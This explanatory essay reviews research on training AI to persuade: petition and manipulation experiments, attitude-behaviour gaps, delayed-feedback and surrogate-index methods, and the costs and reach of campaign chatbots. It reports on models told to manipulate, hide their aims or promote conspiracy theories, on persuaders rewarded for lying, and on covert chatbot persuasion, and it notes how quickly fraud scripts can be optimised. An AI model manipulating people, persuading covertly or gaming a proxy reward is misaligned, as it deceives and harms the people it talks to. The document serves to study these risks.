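Liu and colleagues gave process rewards after each turn of a conversation, but these measured only the change in the listener's attitude. If a reassuring lie won the listener over in the second turn, the persuader would earn its reward sooner. A reward can discourage the lie only if part of it depends on what the persuader said or did.

Checking claims is the most direct way to tell rational persuasion from manipulation. It works best against fabrication but doesn't catch misleading selections of true facts. Suppose someone arguing that a vaccine is dangerous lists ten real deaths that occurred soon after vaccination, but leaves out that millions of people had the vaccine and that about as many deaths would have occurred without it. Every claim in the list would pass a fact-check.

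Costello and colleagues found signs of this in their third experiment. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 5.1 points on average.

Auditing a persuader's tactics can catch some of what fact-checking misses, such as threats, but it depends on having a good list of tactics and a judge that can recognise them in new forms. The Old Bailey auditor also had the full list of evidence for each case. No such list exists for an ordinary conversation about immigration or a used car, so an auditor has to work out which facts are missing.

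Developers could also ask people again after telling them everything relevant that the persuader distorted or left out. Costello and colleagues did something similar for ethical reasons. After promoting a conspiracy theory, the AI told participants that it had misled them and corrected its false claims. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

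The correction in the first experiment lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, corrections after conversations against a theory left the reduction in belief intact. A reward based on people's final beliefs would therefore have favoured the honest side, while one based on their beliefs right after the conversation would have treated both sides about equally.

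But a correction is also an attempt to persuade. Participants ended up less convinced than they had been at the start, so the second conversation did more than undo the first. If the AI making the corrections were biased or mistaken, the reward would favour persuaders with the same bias or mistakes. The method also takes more of each participant's time and requires someone who knows what the persuader left out. It would do little about open pressure, because the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York might feel just as guilty after someone explained her father's tactics.

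None of these checks would satisfy Klenk. A model trained with penalties may resemble Gorin's politician, using honest arguments because they earn the most reward, and might lie again where the penalty no longer applies. The limited evidence is fairly encouraging. Wei and colleagues trained their penalised models only on criminal trials, but the models also used fewer misaligned tactics when tested on persuading buyers to view a house and patients to follow nutrition advice.

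## Does changing attitudes change what people do?

In both the Old Bailey and the conspiracy experiments, success meant a change in what listeners said they believed. Most persuaders want people to act, for example by signing, giving, buying or voting. A developer who trains a model on survey answers assumes that the messages that do best in the survey will also be best at getting people to act.

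That assumption can fail even when every message changes both attitudes and behaviour. Suppose a campaign tests two appeals for the same petition. A factual appeal raises support by 8 points on a 100-point scale and brings in 5 extra signatures per 100 readers. An urgent appeal raises support by only 4 points but brings in 9 extra signatures per 100 readers. A model rewarded for raising support would learn to write factual appeals and collect fewer signatures. A model is trained on the differences between messages, so surveys are a good training signal only if the messages that change attitudes most also change behaviour most.

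### Earlier research on the gap

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines reviews covering 426 studies that measured people's attitudes and later their behaviour. The average correlation between the two was 0.30, so attitudes accounted for about 9% of the variation in what people did. In studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.14.

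Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, reviewed 88 studies and found that attitudes match behaviour more closely when the measures of each are equally specific. For example, someone's opinion of going for a run tomorrow should be a better guide to whether they go than their opinion of exercise in general. Kraus also found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reported behaviour.

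Experimental results are more encouraging, at least for health. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran et al., 2016) reviewed interventions that had succeeded in changing attitudes. According to Conner and Norman, 87 such interventions shifted attitudes by an average of 0.47 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.38.

Strengthening people's intentions, meaning what they say they will do, also tends to change their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and found that behaviour changed by 0.36. Interventions with larger effects on intentions usually had larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.57), as a developer would hope. But in 15 other experiments, behaviour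 changed by 0.20 standard deviations even though intentions barely changed.

### The petition experiments

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026), Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the same holds for conversations with AI. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the model to get the person to sign, and not to reveal that aim. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic such as recycling.

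People who said they wanted to sign the petition had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished as having signed.

| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
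| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points, or about 8p | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the sponsor | +2.3, out of a possible 100 | Not measured |

The effects on signing were at least comparable to those in earlier experiments with face-to-face canvassing or direct messages, although those experiments varied widely. The effect on the clicking task, which took the most effort, is much less certain. It came partly from a petition about child poverty, and without that petition it could easily have been due to chance.

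### Which conversations worked best

The September experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. Versions that were better at raising support for the petition did not produce noticeably more signatures (r = 0.05). In March, the researchers compared eight persuasive strategies and again found no detectable correlation between the strategies' effects on attitudes and their effects on behavior (r = 0.18).

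One of the eight strategies, giving people facts and evidence about the issue, had done very well in earlier experiments on political opinions. It was again among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values through small commitments to a pledge added 20.6. The most effective strategy, which let the model combine all the others freely, added 23.7.

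Giving people information had produced the same pattern in September. Instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Both raised signing by nearly the same amount, about 12 and 13 points respectively.

In both experiments, the versions people said they learned more from also tended to change attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). Reported learning had no clear connection with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

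Every March strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, including some that did not clearly change attitudes. A developer who looked only at the attitude ratings would have discarded some effective strategies.

### Persuading and mobilising

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues explain these results using political science's distinction between persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree or are undecided, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

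Suppose 60 out of 100 people already support a petition, but only 20 of them would sign it. If an AI system gets another 15 supporters to sign, the number of signatures rises from 20 to 35 without anyone changing their opinion. If the system instead turns ten opponents into lukewarm supporters, average support will rise, but perhaps none of the ten will care enough to sign.

The data fit this explanation. The effects on attitudes came mainly from people who had not strongly supported the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from strong supporters. The researchers checked whether this was because strong supporters had little room to move up the seven-point scale, and concluded that it was not. They had not planned the comparison between strong supporters and others in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

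Conner and Norman's review suggests another reason why facts might have little effect on behaviour. People's expectations of how pleasant or interesting an activity will be predict changes in their behaviour better than their beliefs about how useful or healthy it is. Learning that a petition is important doesn't make filling in a form less tedious. Nobody has tested whether this explains the petition results.

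### How much can 23 comparisons show?

The researchers did not detect a correlation, but they had too few conditions to rule one out. A measured correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.47 and 0.55. For a measured correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions, the range is about −0.60 to 0.79. The researchers could therefore have missed a relationship nearly as strong as the one Webb and Sheeran found for intentions.

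Chance errors also weaken a measured correlation. Each condition in September had only about 430 people, so its signing rate could easily be off by 2 points, which matters because the differences between conditions may have been small. In March, the strategies' effects on signing all fell within 7.5 points of each other. The effects varied about three times as much as chance alone would produce, so most of that variation was probably real, but eight strategies are very few for measuring a correlation.

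Even a weak correlation might be useful. The reward model that improved Meta's advertisements had a correlation of only about 0.22 with click rates. A developer with enough cheap survey answers could still use them to increase signatures if the true correlation between attitudes and signing is 0.18, but not if it is zero.

Older research on written and broadcast messages also gives reason for caution. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) compared the effects of 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. These studies provide much more evidence than 23 conditions can, but they predate today's chatbots.

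O'Keefe found that intentions were especially good at showing which message would change behaviour more. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues correlated signing with support for the petition, but someone can support a petition without meaning to sign it. Answers to "How likely are you to sign this?" might have matched the signatures better, and the question is also closer to the action in Kraus's sense. A developer who has to rely on surveys should therefore probably ask people what they intend to do as well as what they think.

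Google DeepMind has also measured both beliefs and actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Others read cards that argued for one side. The chat results below come from the version in which the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The second column covers only people who initially disagreed with the side the AI or the cards argued for.

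| Subject | Came over to the other side, cards → AI | Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Committed some of their bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% → 49% | 34% → 40% | 12% → 15%, possibly chance |
| Investing | 35% → 65% | 17% → 20%, possibly chance | 52% → 62% |
| Supplements | 46% → 55% | 20% → 21%, possibly chance | 10% → 11%, possibly chance |

The AI had its largest effect on both beliefs and money in investing, and its smallest on both in supplements. That suggests some connection between the two, but the comparison covers only three subjects with different actions. The petition result is also hard to interpret, because people saw a petition that matched their final opinion. Anyone who changed sides therefore got a different petition to sign. Some of the increase may reflect how many people ended up on the AI's side rather than a greater willingness to act.

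Conversations with the model told to be manipulative changed more people's minds about supplements than the cards did, but hardly any more people paid for a trial. A developer who measured only stated preferences would have counted this as a success.

### Small actions and large ones

All the actions in these experiments were easy. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and people donated from money they had just earned by taking part. The results may not carry over to harder actions such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

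The gap between what people say and what they do may well be wider for difficult actions. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is harder to achieve. Sheeran and colleagues found that interventions had larger effects when they aimed to increase a behaviour, such as exercise, than when they aimed to reduce one, such as snacking. Changing attitudes also had less effect on things people do often, such as eating, than on things they do occasionally, such as cancer screening.

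An action's difficulty may also change which tactics work. Someone who already supports a petition may need only a prompt to sign it, while someone deciding whether to give up meat might need good reasons and a practical plan. If so, information could matter more for giving up meat than it did for signatures.

### Training on the action itself

For the argument that measurement makes persuasion easy to train, the petition experiments have two consequences that point in opposite directions.

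If surveyed attitudes do not track behaviour, a model trained on them could get better at changing opinions without getting better at moving people to act. The argument would then fail, because it depends on gains in the training measure carrying over to consequential behaviour. Such a model would still have some influence on what people do, since even the fact-based strategy raised signing by 16.2 points. But further training on attitudes might not increase that effect, and might even reduce it if the training displaced tactics that mobilise supporters.

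A developer who wants signatures does not need to ask about attitudes. Signatures and small donations are recorded within minutes of the conversation, so they are almost as easy to collect as survey answers. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so by the usual sample-size formula, about 700 people per strategy would be enough to distinguish two strategies whose signing rates differ by 7.5 percentage points. At seven minutes each, those 1,400 conversations would take about 160 hours, compared with the 8,400 hours behind the reward model for political opinions. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point would take about 39,000 people per strategy, which is impractical in a paid experiment but not on a popular campaigning website.

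Choosing a persuasion method by its effect on action may already have made AI more persuasive. Before the donation contest with professional canvassers, the researchers picked an approach for the AI that earlier work had linked to action, and the AI then increased donations by more than the canvassers did. The researchers did not train a model on donations, so we don't know how much more such training would increase them. The narrow range of effects in March suggests that switching between known strategies would bring modest gains. Reinforcement learning might find better strategies, but a test of eight sets of written instructions cannot show whether it would.

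Training on signatures would also reward different methods. Rewarding a model for changing political attitudes encourages it to make many factual claims, which an auditor can check. Several of the strategies that collected more signatures work differently, such as by making people imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. These strategies don't need false statements, so fact-checking would not catch them, and some come close to what philosophers call pressure.

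A signature is still a proxy for what most campaigns want. A group that trained its model on signatures might become very good at collecting them from people who already agreed, which would do little for a cause that still has to win over a majority.

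## How can a system learn from votes and purchases that come much later?

A political party that trains a model on petition signatures finds out within minutes whether a conversation worked. If it trained the model on votes, it might have to wait until November to find out whether a conversation in March worked. By then each voter would have seen hundreds of other messages, and most would vote the same way whatever anyone told them.

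Delayed behaviour causes three separate problems. Waiting for it slows down every round of training. Attribution, or deciding which message deserves the credit, becomes harder as other messages accumulate. Because so much else affects a vote or a purchase, the noise can be far larger than the effect of any message. Solving one problem may not help with the others. Adding participants, for example, reduces noise but doesn't shorten the wait.

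### Detecting half a point

Suppose half of a group of registered voters normally turn out, and a campaign wants to be able to detect a message that raises turnout to 50.5%. The variance is 0.25, so the usual formula gives

n per group = 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.005² = 157,000

The campaign would need 314,000 people in total to test one message against no message. US voter records show who voted, so the campaign could measure turnout without a survey. The records don't show whom people voted for, so to measure that, the campaign would have to ask them afterwards, or randomly assign whole districts and compare the vote counts.

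Some campaign groups do run experiments this large. Progressive Turnout Project and The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards* (2023) describes a test of handwritten postcards on 5.3 million US voters in 2022. The groups report that their postcards have raised turnout in five field experiments, and that adding social pressure made them work better. The groups are evaluating their own programme, but their reports show that a campaign can learn from turnout if it is willing to wait for the results.

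A national election gives only one round of feedback every few years, even if researchers pay for a larger sample. A system trained on US presidential elections would get five rounds in the next 20 years. Primaries and local elections would add more, though with different voters and issues.

### What field experiments on campaigns have found

Even a campaign that waits for the votes may find little to learn from. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether advertising and personal contact, such as canvassing, change whom Americans vote for in general elections. The average effect was zero, both in these experiments and in nine new ones of their own.

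"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" reports effects in only two rare situations. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. Training a model on those early measurements would have rewarded it for persuasion that did not lead to votes.

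These experiments mostly tested small amounts of campaigning. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a very large amount. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning US organisation, spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It kept a random group of voters out of the programme. Over eight months, the people it targeted and could reach saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

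The programme's estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, so the experiment would probably have detected a change of about a third of a point. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among likely Biden supporters and fell by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters, which suggests that the advertisements had some effect. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and found larger effects, but did not dispute the original findings. Neither team could tell whether anyone had switched candidates.

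Acronym's programme also illustrates the attribution problem. It used 536 different advertisements, and the experiment compared the whole set with no advertisements. Testing each one separately for a half-point effect would take 536 × 157,000, or about 84 million people, but the five states had 31 million registered voters. Picking the advertisement with the best measured result would take less data, but the choice would depend mostly on luck if the true effects differ by much less than half a point.

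In a newer experiment, described in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates or donations.

But the uncertainty was large. The main estimate was that $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook gained a party about 14 net votes, with a plausible range from a loss of 1 to a gain of 30. An earlier study estimated that television advertising gained about 6 votes per $1,000. So even with tens of thousands of people in the experiment, Facebook advertising could have been anywhere from worthless to five times as effective as television.

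Allcott and colleagues also found that 46% of the presidential advertisements seen by Facebook users in the control group asked for donations, while only 26% tried to persuade. Quick feedback may partly explain the difference, because a campaign can improve its appeals for donations every day but its appeals for votes only every few years. The figures don't prove this, since campaigns need money regardless of what they can measure.

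### Learning from purchases before they happen

Purchases happen more often than elections, but many people buy days or weeks after they click on an advertisement. Advertising companies therefore set a conversion window, which is how long they wait before deciding that a click did not lead to a purchase. The window is 30 days in a widely used dataset from the advertising company Criteo, according to *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020).

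A system that always waits 30 days for results learns from behaviour that is a month old. If it instead counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a refusal, it mislabels the people who will buy later. Suppose 10% of the people who click on an honest sofa advertisement eventually buy, but only 3% buy on the first day. Another version falsely says the offer ends tonight. Only 6% of the people who click on it ever buy, but 5% buy on the first day. A system retrained every night on that day's sales would favour the version with the false deadline.

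Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, addressed this by adding a second model, which predicts how long buyers take. If p is the chance that someone will ever buy, and s is the share of buyers who take longer than the time that has passed, then by Bayes' rule

P(will still buy | has not bought yet) = p × s / (1 − p + p × s)

For the honest advertisement, 10% of people who click eventually buy (p = 0.10), and 70% of those buyers take longer than a day (s = 0.7). Someone who hasn't bought after one day therefore still has a 7% chance of doing so. If only 2% of buyers take longer than four weeks, the chance after four weeks is about 0.2%. The system can treat four-week-old clicks without a purchase as refusals and avoid drawing conclusions from day-old ones.

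More recent systems divide the window into parts. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, train a separate output for each period on people who had not bought before it began. If the predicted chances are 4% for the first day, 3% for the rest of the week and 2% for the rest of the month, the overall chance of a purchase is

1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 8.7%

The first output can be trained on yesterday's clicks, and only the last has to wait a month for its data. In tests on records from Criteo and a marketing company, the method matched or beat every alternative the team tried.

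Shoppers who click today will buy on different days, so a system can use the early purchases to learn about the later ones. Elections don't provide this early information because everyone who hears a political message in March votes on the same day, apart from those who vote early.

### Did the advertisement cause the sale?

Delay models predict who will buy, but a person who clicks on an advertisement for running shoes may have been about to buy them anyway. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, show how much such buyers can distort estimates of an advertisement's effect. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even when one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, that existing difference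 is 600 times as large as the break-even effect.

Random assignment removes that bias but leaves the noise. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and financial companies, most of which reached millions of people. In a typical retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents per person and half of the revenue from each sale was profit, so a 25% return required an extra 35 cents of sales per person. Individual spending had a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The formula gives

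n per group = 15.7 × 75² / 0.35² ≈ 720,000

That is enough only to show that a very profitable campaign had any effect, but a model has to learn which of two messages works better. To distinguish an advertisement that returns 25% from one that returns 15%, the company would have to detect a difference of 2.8 cents in average sales, which would take about 113 million people per group.

The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median plausible range for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of 25% could therefore mean anything from losing a quarter of the money to gaining three quarters. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small companies or new products, whose sales can be less erratic relative to the effect of advertising.

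Baidu counted purchases instead of dollars, which removes some of the noise. But purchases were still too rare for Meta, which trained AdLlama on clicks.

### Predicting the late outcome from early signals

The standard way round the wait is to find early signals that predict the late outcome and measure those. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues combined many such signals into a single prediction, called a surrogate index. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), it is

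μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, such as whether a customer still subscribes after a year. S is the set of early signals, such as visits in the first week, and X is what the company knew about the person beforehand. The index is the average late outcome among past customers with the same signals and background. To estimate the long-term effect of a message, the company runs a short randomised experiment and subtracts the average index in the control group from the average index among those who got the message.

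Early signals can stand in for a later vote or purchase only if the message affects that outcome entirely through those signals. Among people with the same signals and background, those who received the message must have the same average late outcome as those who didn't. The link between signals and outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

A charity could easily break these assumptions. Suppose its records show that donors give £4 in total over two years for every £1 in their first gift. The charity uses four times the first gift as its index and tests two appeals on similar groups.

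| | Average first gift | Index | Real total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly appeal | £5 | £20 | £20 |
| Pushy appeal | £7 | £28 | £15 |

The pushy appeal raises the index by £8 but lowers the real total by £5. In the old records, people who gave more at first also gave more later because they were more generous. Pressure increases the first gift without making anyone more generous. It also makes some donors resentful, so they give less later, and the size of the first gift doesn't show this. A model trained on the index would become pushier and cost the charity money.

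Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that it can happen when a change to a product raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

### How platforms predict whether users will stay

Companies that run recommender systems face this risk every day. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical task was to use clicks, comments and return visits from a seven-day test to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users in six months.

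The experts thought short tests usually get the direction of the long-term effect right. They often found it hard to improve on the simplest prediction, the short-term effect on the same measure. The report cites *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months of data in 95% of cases. It concluded that running more short tests was probably more useful than measuring long-term effects directly.

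The size of an effect is harder to predict. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. At Pinterest, an experiment with notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but only 2.5% later.

Reversals are rare, but several of the known cases involve the kind of content that a badly chosen reward encourages.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
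|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

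In all three cases, a system that learned only from the early results would have chosen more clickbait, trashier videos or more nagging. Long delays can therefore both slow learning and hide the harm manipulation does until after the system has learned to use it. The experts thought published examples exaggerate how common reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting to publish. On the other hand, few companies run experiments long enough to find a reversal.

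An index that worked in the past may also fail once a company starts optimising for it. One participant gave the example of using activity on day 7 to predict activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but that activity would then no longer predict activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning would search for such shortcuts far more persistently than a product team.

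Better early signals can help. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested methods for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimate of the effect as actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Choosing them by the index worked about as well as using the full 18 months of revenue, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison could have missed a real difference.

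The experts preferred to build an index from past long-term experiments, since users who are active early may stay longer just because they have more free time. But a company needs at least as many such experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have enough. A political campaign is in a much worse position, because it needs experiments that recorded both early answers and real votes. If most of those experiments found no effect on votes, they can't show which early signals predict an effect.

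### Which kinds of influence are slow to learn?

Elections are probably the slowest outcome to learn from, because the wait is long, voters hear many competing messages, and the effects are tiny. Lasting changes in belief are easier to study, since researchers can choose when to ask again, but people drop out. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for a policy that would help illegal immigrants attend college. The effect of these conversations on support for pro-immigration policies was 0.363 points on a five-point scale right afterward and 0.206 points five weeks later. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered the second survey.

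Because the later effect was smaller and fewer people answered, the researchers would have needed over four times as many people at the start to measure it with the same relative precision. Waiting longer would probably require even more people, since most of AI's effect in the contest with expert debaters had disappeared after five to ten months.

Long relationships, such as those between users and AI companions, are hard to learn from even for a company with millions of users, which can observe enough of them that noise need not be a problem. If the company wants to know what builds trust over a year, each attempt takes a year and includes thousands of replies, any of which might have mattered. The company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

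Clicks and sign-ups have none of these problems, and small payments have few of them. Fraud may be the easiest case, because a fraudster usually learns quickly whether the money has arrived. Almost nobody sends money to a stranger unprompted, so the fraudster has little doubt about what caused a payment and doesn't need a control group. A fraudster would need to try each script on only about 2,300 people to distinguish one that works on 1% of people from one that works on 2%. Romance scams take several months, so fraudsters learn from them more slowly, but they also end with a clear result.

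### Can a system practise on fast outcomes?

A system may be able to learn persuasion from donations and survey answers instead of votes. People learn to sell by making many small sales, then use the same skills on large contracts. Similarly, a model trained on donations and survey answers could become good at explaining, answering objections and winning trust, and a party could then use it in an election.

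There is some evidence that early results predict later ones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy had an initial effect of 0.349 points, of which 0.196 (56%) remained after five weeks. The chatbot and the video therefore kept almost the same share of their effects, so the early survey gave the right comparison between them. However, two messages are too few to establish a rule, and the follow-up measured opinions rather than votes.

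*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the group Working America ran early field experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. Follow-up studies found that those groups of voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, using the results to choose voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. The group carried over its knowledge of whom to talk to, so the example doesn't show that practice at persuading also carries over.

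Other evidence suggests that transfer can fail completely. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of online advertisements encouraging people to register to vote. The advertisements reached many people and got relatively high engagement but had no detectable effect on registrations, so a model trained on that engagement might have learned nothing useful about registration. In the petition experiments, too, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not noticeably better at getting signatures.

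In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that answered questions about the state's November 2024 referendums. It helped people answer detailed questions about the proposals, but had no clear effect on whether they said they voted or on how they voted. The researchers designed it to inform people, so we can learn little from the result about a chatbot trained to persuade.

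None of these studies trained a language model on a fast outcome and then measured its effect on a slow one. Such a test would be much easier than training on votes. Sigerson and colleagues note that even one long-term experiment can help a company check a prediction, although learning to make the prediction takes many experiments. A party could train a model on donations, then have the trained and untrained versions each contact 157,000 voters before the next election, which would be enough to detect a half-point difference in turnout. If the trained version did no better, the party might have to wait years to test another.

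## What limits AI persuasion outside experiments?

A party that trained a model on donations would still have to get voters to talk to it. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying their listeners. Elsewhere, the total influence of a message is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

Training on changes of opinion mainly improves the third factor, because the training data come only from people who had already agreed to have the conversation and leave out anyone who would have ignored the invitation.

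Suppose a campaign can contact 100,000 voters either with a short text message or with an invitation to chat with an AI system.

| | Short message | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 10% read it | 1% have the chat |
| Effect per person | 2 points | 12 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | Half | Half |
| Extra supporters | 100 | 60 |

The chat is six times as persuasive as the short message but wins fewer supporters. If training increased the chat's effect by a third, about what the political reward model did for the Llama models, it would win only 80 supporters. The campaign could match the short message by getting 1.7% of voters to chat instead of 1%.

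### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework separates receiving a message from accepting it, and they compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning on both. At the time, chatbots were no better at getting people to accept a message. In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's arguments about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage were not consistently more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

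To compare costs, the researchers started from an earlier result in which a video and a chatbot each raised support for a policy by about 5 points, measured a month later. People watch videos less attentively on YouTube than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video's effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the effect to 0.05 points, or one voter persuaded per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, each persuaded voter costs $100.

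For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that the full 5-point effect would remain.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

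The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot looks cheaper mainly because they discounted the video's effect by 99% and did not discount the chatbot's. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The $53 figure also includes anyone who typed a single message to the chatbot. Counting only people who typed at least two would raise it to about $73.

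The cheapest method was also the hardest to expand. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to gain 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 on Meta's platforms, 73 (about one in 113) typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, advertising to half of all American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

Models have become more persuasive since then. In 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement on the immigration policy. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to about $32 to $49. But the newer chatbots typically wrote more than twice as much per conversation as the earlier ones, so the gain may have required more of each person's time.

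These results don't show that more people would start a conversation, either. The listeners in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had also signed up to take part. Most of the effect on their opinions faded within months.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections

US campaigns have experimented with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tadepalli, citing the report, says that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted. They spent far longer with the chatbots than participants in most experiments do, so the chatbots may have influenced them a lot, but the campaign would need a huge list of phone numbers to find many such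 people.

Tadepalli also sees the election results as evidence that AI persuaded few voters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, an AI-generated advertisement also can't answer a voter's objections.

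Foreign influence operations have also had trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to recruit listeners, and it could try to influence them without announcing it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

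- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

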